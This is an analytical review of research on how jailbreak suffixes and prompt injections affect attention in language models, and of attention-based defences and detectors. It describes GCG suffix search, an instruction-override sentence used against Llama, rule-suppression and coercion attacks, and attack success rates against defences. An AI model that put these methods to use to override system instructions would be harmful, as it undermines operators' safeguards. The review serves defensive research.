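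The toxicity task is closer to a real guardrail, because the instruction is to behave more safely and the user's text makes unsafe behaviour more likely. Here the boost didn't help. It scored 0.620 compared with 0.640 for the plain instruction, well within the margin of error of about 0.09. On Google's Gemma 7B, the scores were 0.54 with the boost and 0.59 without it.

The experiments show that a boost can make Llama follow an instruction more closely. They don't test whether the theorem about attack strength holds in a language model, because none of the 15 tasks has an attacker who tries to make the model break the boosted instruction.

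### Later tests of attention as a defence

The closest work to such a test concerns indirect prompt injection. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered the attention on untrusted text, such as web pages and tool outputs, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. In one experiment they applied the same reduction in every head. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, this is equivalent to a constant boost for all the other tokens. The table converts their settings into values of B. In the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, the model uses tools to perform tasks for a user, and the tool outputs contain planted instructions.

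| Boost B | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks successful | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| 1.4 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 2.4 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 3.3 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| learned for each head | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

The small network predicts this pattern. A moderate boost blocks some attacks and even helps the model finish its tasks, presumably because fewer injections distract it from them. A strong boost stops nearly all attacks but also cuts the model off from the information it needs.

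The last row of the table shows the defence that Shilov and colleagues propose. Instead of using one constant, they train a separate set of boosts for each head, 18,432 numbers in all, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. After training, most heads attend less to untrusted text, but a minority attend more. The benchmark results count against Guardieiro and colleagues' argument that choosing heads is unnecessary because a small boost should change little in heads that barely attend to the instruction. A model can apparently use some heads to process a web page and others to follow instructions, whereas the theoretical reasoner has to do both with a single head.

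The learned boosts were also at least partly effective against attackers who adapted to them. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Its best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, and 10% against the learned boosts.

Attackers who could see the model's weights did much better. The defence roughly tripled the computation they needed to succeed in half of the cases, but with the full budget they still broke 90% of the examples on one benchmark, compared with 95% for the undefended model. This fits the theorem, which guarantees only that attacks become harder. The uniform boost was tested only against a fixed attack, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is unknown.

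Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether attention is the right place to intervene. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, they point out that boosting attention to one part of the input necessarily takes weight from the others, and that changing the attention step can make a model up to 2.4 times slower. Their method, V-Steer, changes the value vectors instead and leaves the attention weights as they are. In the heads where the user's text outweighs the system prompt, it enlarges the value vectors of the system prompt and shrinks those of the conflicting text.

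On a benchmark where the system prompt and the user contradict each other, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system prompt in 6.6% of cases. Adding a sentence saying that it must always do so raised this to 10.8%, while V-Steer raised it to 85.6%. Zeng and colleagues also object that InstABoost doesn't by itself ensure that the system prompt prevails. In the small network, too, a boost guarantees the instruction an advantage per row, but k competing rows together still outweigh it if k exceeds m·e^B.

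In the crafting example, changing values instead avoids the loss of context. If the network multiplies the value vectors of the recipes by e² and leaves the attention unchanged, suppressing D→E takes a κ of 7.06, slightly more than with the boost, and the player's recipe for mutton keeps its full contribution of 1.25. The thresholds for forgetting the sheep and adding a fishing rod stay at 2.67 and 0.67, so scaling only the instruction's values protects against suppression but not against the other two attacks. V-Steer's second step, shrinking the conflicting text, would raise those two thresholds as well, if the software can identify which text conflicts.

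More attention to a defensive instruction also doesn't guarantee a better defence. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied students who hide instructions in their work to get better marks from an automatic grader. Three warnings in the prompt reduced Qwen3-4B's attention to the hidden text by between 28% and 54.5%, but the warnings that received more attention didn't necessarily suppress the attack better. The content of an instruction also matters in a language model, whereas every instruction rule in the logic model has equal force once it applies.

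Finally, a constant boost strengthens a safety instruction for every request, including harmless ones. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 1B a one-sentence instruction about being helpful, honest and harmless. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 11.6% to 19.6%. They therefore optimised the instruction to have a large influence on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones. The theoretical reasoner doesn't have this problem, because its guardrails apply only when their conditions hold exactly.

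## The first tests in language models: GPT-2 and Llama

Xue and colleagues repeated their attacks in plain English on GPT-2. They found that GPT-2's internal vectors contain the proof state. A search algorithm found suffixes for all three attacks, and these suffixes share words with the statements they target. When a suffix suppresses a rule, GPT-2's attention to that rule falls. They looked for only this last effect in Llama 2, and found it there too.

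### Crafting recipes in plain English

The GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its rows are 768 numbers wide. Xue and colleagues generated prompts from real Minecraft recipes. Each prompt lists some recipes and starting items, then asks what the player can make. The right answer is a series of sentences like "I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool", followed by a statement that nothing else is possible. Each prompt mixes several chains of recipes. Because the starting items are random, some chains cannot be completed, so a model that copied every recipe would often be wrong.

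The researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on each of three datasets, in which the longest chains have one, three and five steps respectively (T = 1, 3 and 5). Each dataset has 65,536 prompts for training and 16,384 for testing. All three models reached at least 85% accuracy, so they may get up to 15% of the prompts wrong even without an attack.

GPT-2 also differs from the small reasoners in that it writes one derivation per sentence, while they apply all applicable rules at once. If GPT-2 hasn't mentioned the stick yet, it may still do so in a later sentence, so Xue and colleagues can't check maximality round by round. Instead, they check for incompleteness, which means that an item the player could make is still missing when the model stops. An incomplete answer must have skipped an applicable rule, so it also violates maximality.

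They describe their theory's restriction to a single layer as a major limitation, since it may miss behaviour that emerges with more layers. The small reasoners also lack position encoding, which matters a good deal for language model performance.

### Searching for a suffix

Xue and colleagues searched for suffixes with an adapted version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for jailbreaking chatbots. GCG needs a target text for the model to produce, which in an ordinary jailbreak is often a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is how". It starts from an arbitrary suffix and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target more likely. In this experiment it ran for up to 250 rounds, each time shortlisting 16 replacements per position, trying 128 random swaps from the shortlists and keeping the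 best.

The target text is only a means of steering the search. Success depends on a separate criterion, shown here for the sheep-and-log example.

| Attack | Target text | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia about wool | "I have Wool, and so I can create String" | no sentence creates wool, but string, stick, fishing rod and the closing sentence all appear |
| Suppression of wool→string | the whole answer without string and fishing rod | wool, stick and the closing sentence appear, but string and fishing rod don't |
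| State coercion | "I have String, and so I can create Gray Dye" | the answer begins with the target text |

The amnesia tests used 100 items and the suppression tests used 100 rules, with five prompts for each item or rule. The goal was to find one suffix that worked on all five. The coercion tests used 100 generated prompts, with a separate suffix search for each. When a coercion search failed, it was rerun with a longer starting suffix.

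### Success rates

The attack success rate uses the criteria above. The suppression success rate requires only that the targeted steps be missing, even if the rest of the answer is wrong.

| Model | Amnesia: strict | Amnesia: lax | Suppression: strict | Suppression: lax | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | – | – | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| T = 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| T = 5 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

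There are no figures for amnesia at T = 1 because the attack targets intermediate items, which a one-step chain doesn't have. The definition of the strict rate is unclear about whether a suffix had to work on all five of its prompts. The reported error margins of about 0.04 suggest that the rates are based on 100 cases rather than 500 separate prompts.

The rise in amnesia from 0.14 to 0.21 is within the range of chance, but the fall in suppression from 0.29 to 0.11 is not. The small model doesn't predict this fall, because in the hand-set network cancelling one rule automatically removes everything that depends on it, however long the chain. In GPT-2, the difficulty may come from the search, since the target text for suppression is the entire answer, and a longer answer has more tokens to match.

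The lax rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. An answer that leaves out string but makes a stick from a brick counts as a success, and so would an entirely wrong answer. The models make mistakes even without an attack, so they will sometimes skip the targeted step by accident. Xue and colleagues don't report how often this happens with a harmless suffix of the same length.

### Why coercion became the easiest attack

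In GPT-2, coercion always works, while amnesia and suppression mostly fail. The order of difficulty was the reverse in the learned reasoners, where optimised suffixes nearly always achieved amnesia and suppression but achieved coercion less often.

The success criteria explain some of this. Coercion of GPT-2 counts as a success if the answer opens with the right sentence, whereas in the learned reasoners the attack had to impose a whole sequence of states, with a value for every statement. Amnesia and suppression in GPT-2 have to leave the rest of the answer intact, which is a strict requirement for an attack made of odd words. But relaxing that requirement closes only 11% to 30% of the gap between these attacks and coercion, depending on the attack and the model.

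Much of the remaining gap could come from how the suffixes were found. Each coercion suffix had to work on only one prompt, the target sentence was the same all 100 times, and failed searches were retried. Each amnesia suffix was meant to work on five prompts at once. The two attacks are otherwise much alike for the search algorithm, because both target a single opening sentence that isn't justified at that point. If Xue and colleagues had searched for a separate amnesia suffix for each prompt, the success rate might have been far higher.

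The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and for the same reason a coercion rate of 1.0 is weak evidence in its favour. That rate shows that GCG can make a small fine-tuned model begin its answer with one particular false sentence, but GCG is designed to make a model begin with any sentence the attacker chooses.

### Amnesia without forgetting

A more basic problem with the amnesia criterion is that a model can meet it without forgetting the wool. The answer has to leave out the sentence that makes wool and still make string and a fishing rod. The example of a successful attack includes the sentence "I have Wool, and so I can create String", so the model skipped the step that makes wool and then used the wool. DebugML accordingly describes the attack on language models as skipping an intermediate step.

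By the logic's definitions, such an answer violates maximality, because it leaves out the result of a recipe that applied, and soundness, because string appears without any wool in the state. It doesn't violate monotonicity if the proof state is everything the model has written so far, because earlier sentences stay in the text.

If an attacker keeps wool out of the hand-set network's state, the network also can't derive string or the fishing rod, because both depend on wool. That answer would fail the GPT-2 criterion. The amnesia rates of 0.14 and 0.21 thus measure a different failure from the one in the theorem, so they aren't evidence for or against the theorem.

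### Reading the proof state from GPT-2

A linear probe can give some indication of what GPT-2 represents internally, which the written answer doesn't settle. It is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vector. Xue and colleagues trained probes on the last token's vector in each of GPT-2's 12 layers to predict which items belong to the final proof state. They did this for versions of the dataset with 32, 64, 128 and 256 items, which makes 48 probes in all. They fitted each probe to 1,024 or 2,048 prompts and tested it on another 256.

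A prediction counted as accurate only if it was right about every item. Accuracy rose in the deeper layers and fell as the number of items grew. Xue and colleagues take this as support for their binary encoding of proof states.

The probe result is weaker evidence for the encoding than it may appear. The probe answers a yes-or-no question about each item, so its output would be binary however the model stored the information. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that GPT-2 uses it to choose its next sentence or applies the recipes in rounds. Xue and colleagues describe the probes as predicting the state at the end of step-by-step reasoning. If the probe reads the last token of the prompt, the model has worked out much of the answer before writing anything. If it reads the last token of the answer, it may only be detecting items that the model has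 already listed.

When an adversarial suffix was present, the probes had trouble recovering the correct state and tended to find the state the attacker wanted. If the suffix had changed only GPT-2's choice of words and left its internal reasoning correct, a probe should still have found the correct state. On the first reading of the timing, this result suggests that the attack disrupts the inference itself, as it does in the small models, but on the second, the probe could have got the attacker's state from the text.

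### Words shared by suffix and target

If the theory correctly describes how suffixes work, the suffixes that GCG finds should have something in common with the derived rows. For amnesia and coercion, the derived rows have large entries for the statements they target. Xue and colleagues reason that a large positive entry corresponds to using the statement's words in a text. They therefore measured the overlap, which is the share of the target's item words that also occur in the suffix. For amnesia about wool, the target's only item word is "wool"; for coercion, the item words are "string", "gray" and "dye". The researchers then replaced all the shared words in the suffix with "and" and checked whether the attack still worked.

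| Model | Amnesia: overlap | Amnesia: success after replacement | Coercion: overlap | Coercion: success after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | – | – | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| T = 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| T = 5 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The search could choose only tokens that occur in the Minecraft data, which contain little besides item names and a few stock phrases. If there were 500 such tokens, for example, a random 16-token suffix would include a given one about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if it were drawn from GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257. Even 3% is far below the observed overlap, so coincidence doesn't explain it.

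A more serious alternative explanation is that language models tend to repeat recent words, so any search for a suffix that makes GPT-2 write "Gray Dye" will favour "gray" and "dye", whether or not the model reasons as the theory describes. Finding these words in the suffix is compatible with state coercion in the small model, where the attacking row also contains the statements it is supposed to add, but repetition could also explain it.

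For amnesia, the theory predicts the wrong sign. The derived row has a large negative entry for wool, but by Xue and colleagues' analogy, the word "wool" in a suffix acts like a positive entry, so it should add wool to the state. It may do so. If the suffix leads GPT-2 to treat wool as something the player already has, the model could skip making it and go straight on to string, which counts as success. One could test this by listing wool among the starting items, without a suffix, and checking whether the fine-tuned models skip the same sentence.

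For amnesia at T = 3, the attack's reported success rate is 14% with the crucial words in place and 25% after they are replaced. These rates can't have the same denominator, because Xue and colleagues describe the effect of replacement as a significant reduction. The paper's appendix restricts the overlap measure to successful attacks. If the same restriction applies to the replacement test, a quarter of the successful suffixes still worked after replacement, or 3 to 4 of every 100 attempts.

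This is the only reading that makes sense of the table, but the numbers still don't quite fit. A quarter of 14 successes isn't a whole number, and the text mentions a sample of 100 attacks, so this test must have used more attacks than the 100 behind the main success rate, or counted individual prompts. When a suffix shares no words with its target, there is nothing to replace and the attack should still work, which may explain part of the remaining 25%.

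For coercion, the denominators are the same because every attack succeeded, and the drop from 1.0 to between 0.02 and 0.10 is large. The shared words clearly matter to these suffixes, but it is less clear whether they matter more than the other words. GCG tunes all the tokens of a suffix together, so replacing any two or three of them might break it. The results lack a comparison that replaces the same number of suffix tokens that don't occur in the target.

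### Attention on the suppressed rule

For rule suppression, Xue and colleagues looked at attention instead of words. In the learned reasoners, the optimised suffixes had drawn attention away from the targeted rule, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same happens in GPT-2. The table gives the attention weight on the suppressed rule in each layer, averaged over 100 successful attacks.

| Layer | T = 1: no suffix | T = 1: suffix | T = 3: no suffix | T = 3: suffix | T = 5: no suffix | T = 5: suffix |
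|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
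| 9 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Averaged over the layers, attention falls by 66% at T = 1, 68% at T = 3 and 83% at T = 5. The fall is largest in layers 6 to 8. The 100 successes at T = 5 can't all come from 100 attempts, because only 11% of attacks met the strict criterion, so this sample, too, must differ from the one in the main results.

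For each layer, Xue and colleagues take the largest attention weight that any head gives to any token of the rule over 256 steps of text generation, rather than an average over the rule. For a single prompt and a rule of ten tokens, each number is the maximum of about 30,000 weights. A value of 0.95 therefore means that at some step one head put nearly all its attention on a single token of the rule. In the crafting example, by contrast, the hand-set network gives an applicable rule at most a third of its attention.

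### Whether low attention causes the omission

Taking the maximum makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Without a suffix, GPT-2 at some point writes "I have Wool, and so I can create String", and the important words of that sentence are also in the rule. A head that copies words from the prompt would focus sharply on "Wool" and "String" while the model writes them, and the maximum comes from these moments. An attack counts as successful only if the model doesn't write this sentence, so after a successful attack this copying is also missing and the maximum falls.

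This would happen no matter how the suffix worked. Suppose it cancelled the rule by subtraction, like the derived row (α, −β), and left the attention on the rule unchanged until GPT-2 selected its next output. GPT-2 would still omit the sentence, and the table could look much the same. So the table is consistent with low attention causing the omission, but also with the omission causing low attention.

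Xue and colleagues compare attention weights only on the model's own answers, with and without the adversarial suffix. A fairer comparison would use the last step at which the two answers are still identical. If attention on the rule is already lower there, the omission can't have caused the drop. Another option is to give the model the same written answer in both conditions and compare the attention weights at every token.

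They also report no control with a harmless suffix, which would show how much attention a rule loses simply because text follows the prompt. But this control wouldn't solve the problem of copying, because a model with a harmless suffix would still write the sentence. Attention figures for suffixes that GCG tried but that failed to suppress the rule would help somewhat, as would figures for the other recipes in the same prompt. If attention to the other recipes fell just as far but GPT-2 still applied them, low attention would hardly explain why it skipped this one.

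Xue and colleagues write that their theory makes no definitive claims about how large language models behave, but that their experiments suggest a useful empirical connection. DebugML makes a stronger claim in a heading, which says that real jailbreaks "mirror" the ones from the theory. The GPT-2 data support the more cautious wording. To support a stronger claim, researchers have to change the attention weights themselves and see whether the answer changes, as other groups have since done.

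### Fifteen questions for Llama

For larger models, Xue and colleagues wrote 15 cases by hand, made up of three system prompts with five questions each, and used them with the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one prompt, one rule requires the model to answer any question about sweet potatoes with "I only know about regular potatoes", and a second rule allows normal answers about oranges. The other two prompts restrict questions about cats and about snow. The topics are deliberately odd so that the models' safety training should have little influence on the result. The 15 cases cover only three different rules to suppress.

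The adversarial suffix was a plain sentence telling the model to forget its earlier instructions and answer the question, and it worked in all 15 cases. In Llama 2, the attention weight on the suppressed rule, measured as before, fell from an average of 0.66 to 0.46 over the 32 layers. It didn't rise in any layer, but the size of the drop varied: it fell from 0.89 to 0.46 in layer 21 and stayed at 0.40 in layer 5.

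The copying problem is at least as bad here as in GPT-2, because a model that obeys the rule has to repeat a phrase from it word for word. The suffix is also an intelligible command that contradicts the system prompt. Llama may simply have interpreted the command and given it priority, in which case the lower attention results from following the command and answering the question. Nothing in the small reasoners corresponds to interpreting a command to ignore a rule.

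One detail in the Llama data counts against a simple version of the attention theory. In layer 17, the weight on the rule was still 0.80 under attack, compared with 0.99 without the suffix. At least one head in that layer therefore still put most of its attention weight on a token of the rule at some point while Llama 2 broke it. A single head may not matter much to the answer, but this shows that a model can attend strongly to a rule and still break it.

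Xue and colleagues write in the main text that they lacked the computing power to attack Llama 2 with GCG. According to the appendix, they did try it on five of the cases, and in four of them the search found no suffix that suppressed the rule. The sentence they wrote themselves suppressed the rule in all five.

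## Independent measurements of attention during jailbreaks

Xue and colleagues measured attention while GPT-2 and Llama 2 were writing their answers. They couldn't tell whether lower attention to a rule caused the models to skip it or resulted from skipping it. Three groups that didn't start from the logic model have since measured attention at the end of the input, before the model writes anything. One group also changed the attention weights to see whether the answer changed.

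### Blocking attention from the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to produce 1,200 adversarial suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They optimised each suffix for a single harmful request, then tried it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call this share the suffix's universality. They also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

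Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the suffix and the answer to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped these marker tokens from attending to the suffix by setting the raw attention scores to minus infinity in every layer. The attack then failed almost every time, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the first words of the answer, stopped the attack only occasionally.

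The suffix does more than make the model start with a phrase like "Sure". When the researchers wrote a compliant opening into the answer themselves, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the output of the attention step at the marker tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

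These experiments show that the suffix acts mainly through a few positions at the end of the input. The theoretical reasoner works similarly, since its next proof state comes only from the bottom row. But blocking can't show whether a suffix subtracts from a conclusion or draws attention away from a rule. In the hand-set network, giving the attacking row zero weight makes it harmless in either case.

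### How much the suffix contributes

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the last marker token reads. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. If Y is the sum of all contributions in a layer and Y_T the sum for one part of the prompt, the dominance of that part is

dominance = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The dominances of all the parts sum to 1, but a single part can have a negative value or one above 1.

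The same formula applies to the crafting example. The following table gives the attacking row's dominance in round 1, with μ = 5 and a copy of the facts below the row, as before.

| Attack | Attacking row | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel D→E | (D, −E) | 0 |
| Forget A | −3 for A | 0.43 |
| Force exactly {F} | +3 for F, −3 for all others | 1.29 |
| Draw attention away, λ = 10 | −1 for every condition, −E | 1.00 |

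The first row has no dominance because it exactly cancels the recipe. This leaves zero in the stick's position, so neither the recipe nor the attacking row contributes to the total.

In Gemma2-2B, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, averaged over the upper half of the layers and 30 harmful requests. The other suffixes included random characters, unrelated text, style instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request itself contributed very little. This looks more like state coercion or a loss of attention than the exact cancellation that Xue and colleagues derived for rule suppression. However, the measure covers everything the last token reads, so it could miss a cancellation that affects only refusal.

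More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in layer 20 was ρ = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean identical rankings. This leaves about 70% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues counted only attacks that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. The attention figures for GPT-2 could not rule out that explanation.

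### Damping the strongest contributions

To counter the attack, Ben-Tov and colleagues selected the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the marker tokens that had the highest attention weights, and multiplied those contributions by 0.1. They tested this on about 1,500 GCG prompts, 60% of which had worked against the undefended models. They also used AlpacaEval to check the quality of the models' ordinary answers and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check their general knowledge.

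| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Damping has little downside and, unlike Guardieiro and colleagues' boost, doesn't require anyone to mark the instruction. But the suffixes in these prompts were optimised against undefended models, so the results don't show how well damping works against an attacker who takes it into account.

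The success of damping in these three models suggests that a suffix does harm through what it adds as well as through the attention it takes from the request. Damping takes place after softmax, so it doesn't return that attention to the request. In the hand-set network, damping a row that has drawn nearly all the attention wouldn't help, because the recipes would still get almost none and the stick would still be missing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because layer normalisation can scale up the contributions that remain.

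### Attention to the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention weights in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For 100 harmful requests, they compared the attention on the request with and without the attacker's added text. They call the ratio the attention rate, and measured it in every head just before the model wrote its first token.

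In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The starting value reflects the attention the request loses simply because 60 tokens follow it, and the further fall occurred during the optimisation. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues also studied two attacks that use readable text. AutoDAN embeds the request in an elaborate scenario, and many-shot jailbreaking precedes it with invented conversations in which an assistant complies. These attacks don't always move gradually from failure to success, so the researchers created intermediate versions by replacing part of the added text with the letter x. The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This is weaker evidence than the GCG result, because any meaningful text may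 draw more attention than a row of x's. Harmless text of the same length would have been a better comparison.

Their defence, Attention Sharpening, divides the raw scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 before softmax, and keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged. This gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. For example, raw scores of 2, 2 and 0 normally give weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, but T = 0.5 changes these to 0.496, 0.496 and 0.009.

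The researchers compared it with Token Highlighter, which shrinks the vectors of influential tokens, and SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. All the test prompts had succeeded against the undefended models. The numbers are averages over the four models.

| Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7% |
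| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1% |

Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, so Attention Sharpening's main advantage is that it requires no extra computation. Attention Sharpening also helped against GCG attacks that took the defence into account. At T = 0.2, their average success rate was 0.23, compared with 0.42 without the defence. Most of this reduction came from the more vulnerable models. The rate fell from 0.63 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.11 to 0.09 in Llama3.1-8B.

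The hand-set network doesn't predict this benefit. All its applicable rows score 0, and 0 divided by T is still 0, so sharpening does nothing against the three derived attacks. It strengthens an attack that draws attention away, because at T = 0.2 the row that scored 40 would score 200. Hu and colleagues offer two explanations of why sharpening works in real models. It may concentrate attention on the harmful request, which the model then refuses. Or it may concentrate attention on the attacker's text, in which case the defence succeeds without restoring attention to the request, because the model loses track of the request and gives a harmless answer.

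### Attention to the original instruction

The closest match to the logic model comes from work on prompt injection. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave models an instruction, such as to correct the grammar of a text, followed by data that sometimes contained a competing instruction. In Llama 3 8B, attention from the last input token to the original instruction fell when the data contained an attack, and it fell further with more successful types of attack. This resembles Xue and colleagues' experiments on rule suppression, in which the suppressed rule loses attention.

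The effect was concentrated in a small number of heads. Hung and colleagues found them by using 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injection, and keeping the heads where the two groups were clearly separated. These were about 0.3% of all heads in Llama 3 8B. Their detector averages the attention that these heads pay to the instruction and flags the input if the average is too low.

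The detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, the detector scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on one benchmark and between 0.97 and 0.99 on another. When it used all attention heads instead of the selected few, its score for Llama 3 8B on the second benchmark fell from 0.986 to 0.821. Averaging over a whole model can therefore obscure a large change in the selected heads.

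The detector performed much worse when models used tools. Kawasaki and Lee (*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026) confirmed the high scores on short texts with the same five models, but the average score on tasks from AgentDojo was only 0.57. In these tasks, the injected instruction is inside a long tool output, and attention on the user's instruction was about the same with and without an attack. Hung and colleagues had concluded from a test on Llama 3 that the length of the data makes little difference.

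The logic model predicts part of this failure. If all applicable rows have equal scores, adding one hostile row to five others lowers the attention weight on each of the five by a sixth, but adding one to a hundred lowers each weight by about 1%. A detector that looks for a fall in attention therefore has little to detect in a long input, even if the attack works.

The small-transformer model doesn't predict another of Kawasaki and Lee's findings. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads paid a larger share of their attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo task contained an attack. A network with one head can't reproduce such differences between heads. A classifier that gives each head its own positive or negative weight reached an average AUROC of 0.94 across the five models when trained on AgentDojo tasks, but only 0.62 when trained on simple synthetic examples. The AgentDojo set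 had only 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results suggest that attention contains information about these attacks, but in a different pattern from the one in short prompts.

### Whether the rule or the request loses attention

To refuse a request, the reasoner needs a rule and facts that meet its conditions. The studies differ in which of these loses attention.

| Study | Where the rule is | What loses attention | Models |
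|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | prompt | the rule | learned reasoners, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B |
| Hung and colleagues | prompt | the original instruction | five models, 1.5B–9B |
| Hu and colleagues | weights | the harmful request | four models, 7B–9B |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | weights | the harmful request, measured by its contribution | mainly Gemma2-2B |

A refusal learned in training has no position in the input, so Hu and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues could only measure attention to the request. Their results therefore don't test whether attacks work by drawing attention away from a rule in the prompt.

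In the logic model, a request that receives too little attention is like a missing condition. If "asks about bombs" never enters the proof state, the earlier guardrail about administrators and bombs doesn't apply, and leaving out the rejection is correct given that state. The error is the network's earlier failure to register what the user was asking. Of the three attacks, this is closest to fact amnesia, although amnesia about a starting fact comes too late to block a rule that applies in the first round.

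The two patterns need different defences. If the rule loses attention, boosting the system prompt should help. If the request loses attention, that boost may do nothing, because in the hand-set network it makes attacks harder only when an instruction rule applies. Boosting the request instead would require software that can separate it from the attacker's additions, and might also strengthen the demand to carry it out. Damping and sharpening don't require this separation.

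These measurements were taken at the end of the input, before the answer begins, but each token of the answer can also attend to the request. The model may therefore attend to the request too little at first to refuse it, but enough later to answer it.

Three more detailed studies from 2026 all find more than a general loss of attention. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares average attention maps for harmless and jailbreak prompts in three chat models, and finds changes in particular places rather than throughout the network. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) finds that the components that matter most for a jailbreak attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. The researchers interpret this as a sign of competition between safety constraints and the attacker's instructions. Guardieiro and colleagues also describe instruction following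 as a competition.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) separates the contributions of the harmful words from those of the surrounding jailbreak text, in models with 8 billion weights and in Llama-3-70B. In the 70B model, the jailbreak text had a median contribution of about −4 in one group of attention heads and about +2 in another, while contributions from the harmful words were near zero in both. The researchers conclude that the attack suppresses the first group but leaves a signal of harm in the second.

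The negative contributions bear on the open question of whether real tokens can act like the negative rows in Xue and colleagues' attacks. In Llama-3-70B, ordinary text seems to subtract from a safety-relevant signal in some heads, but it also adds to a similar signal in others, so the effect is much less uniform than in the derived attacks.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Other researchers study what a model's internal vectors represent instead of where it attends. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that refusal depends on a single direction in these vectors, meaning one weighted sum of their entries. Removing the component along this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The result held for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

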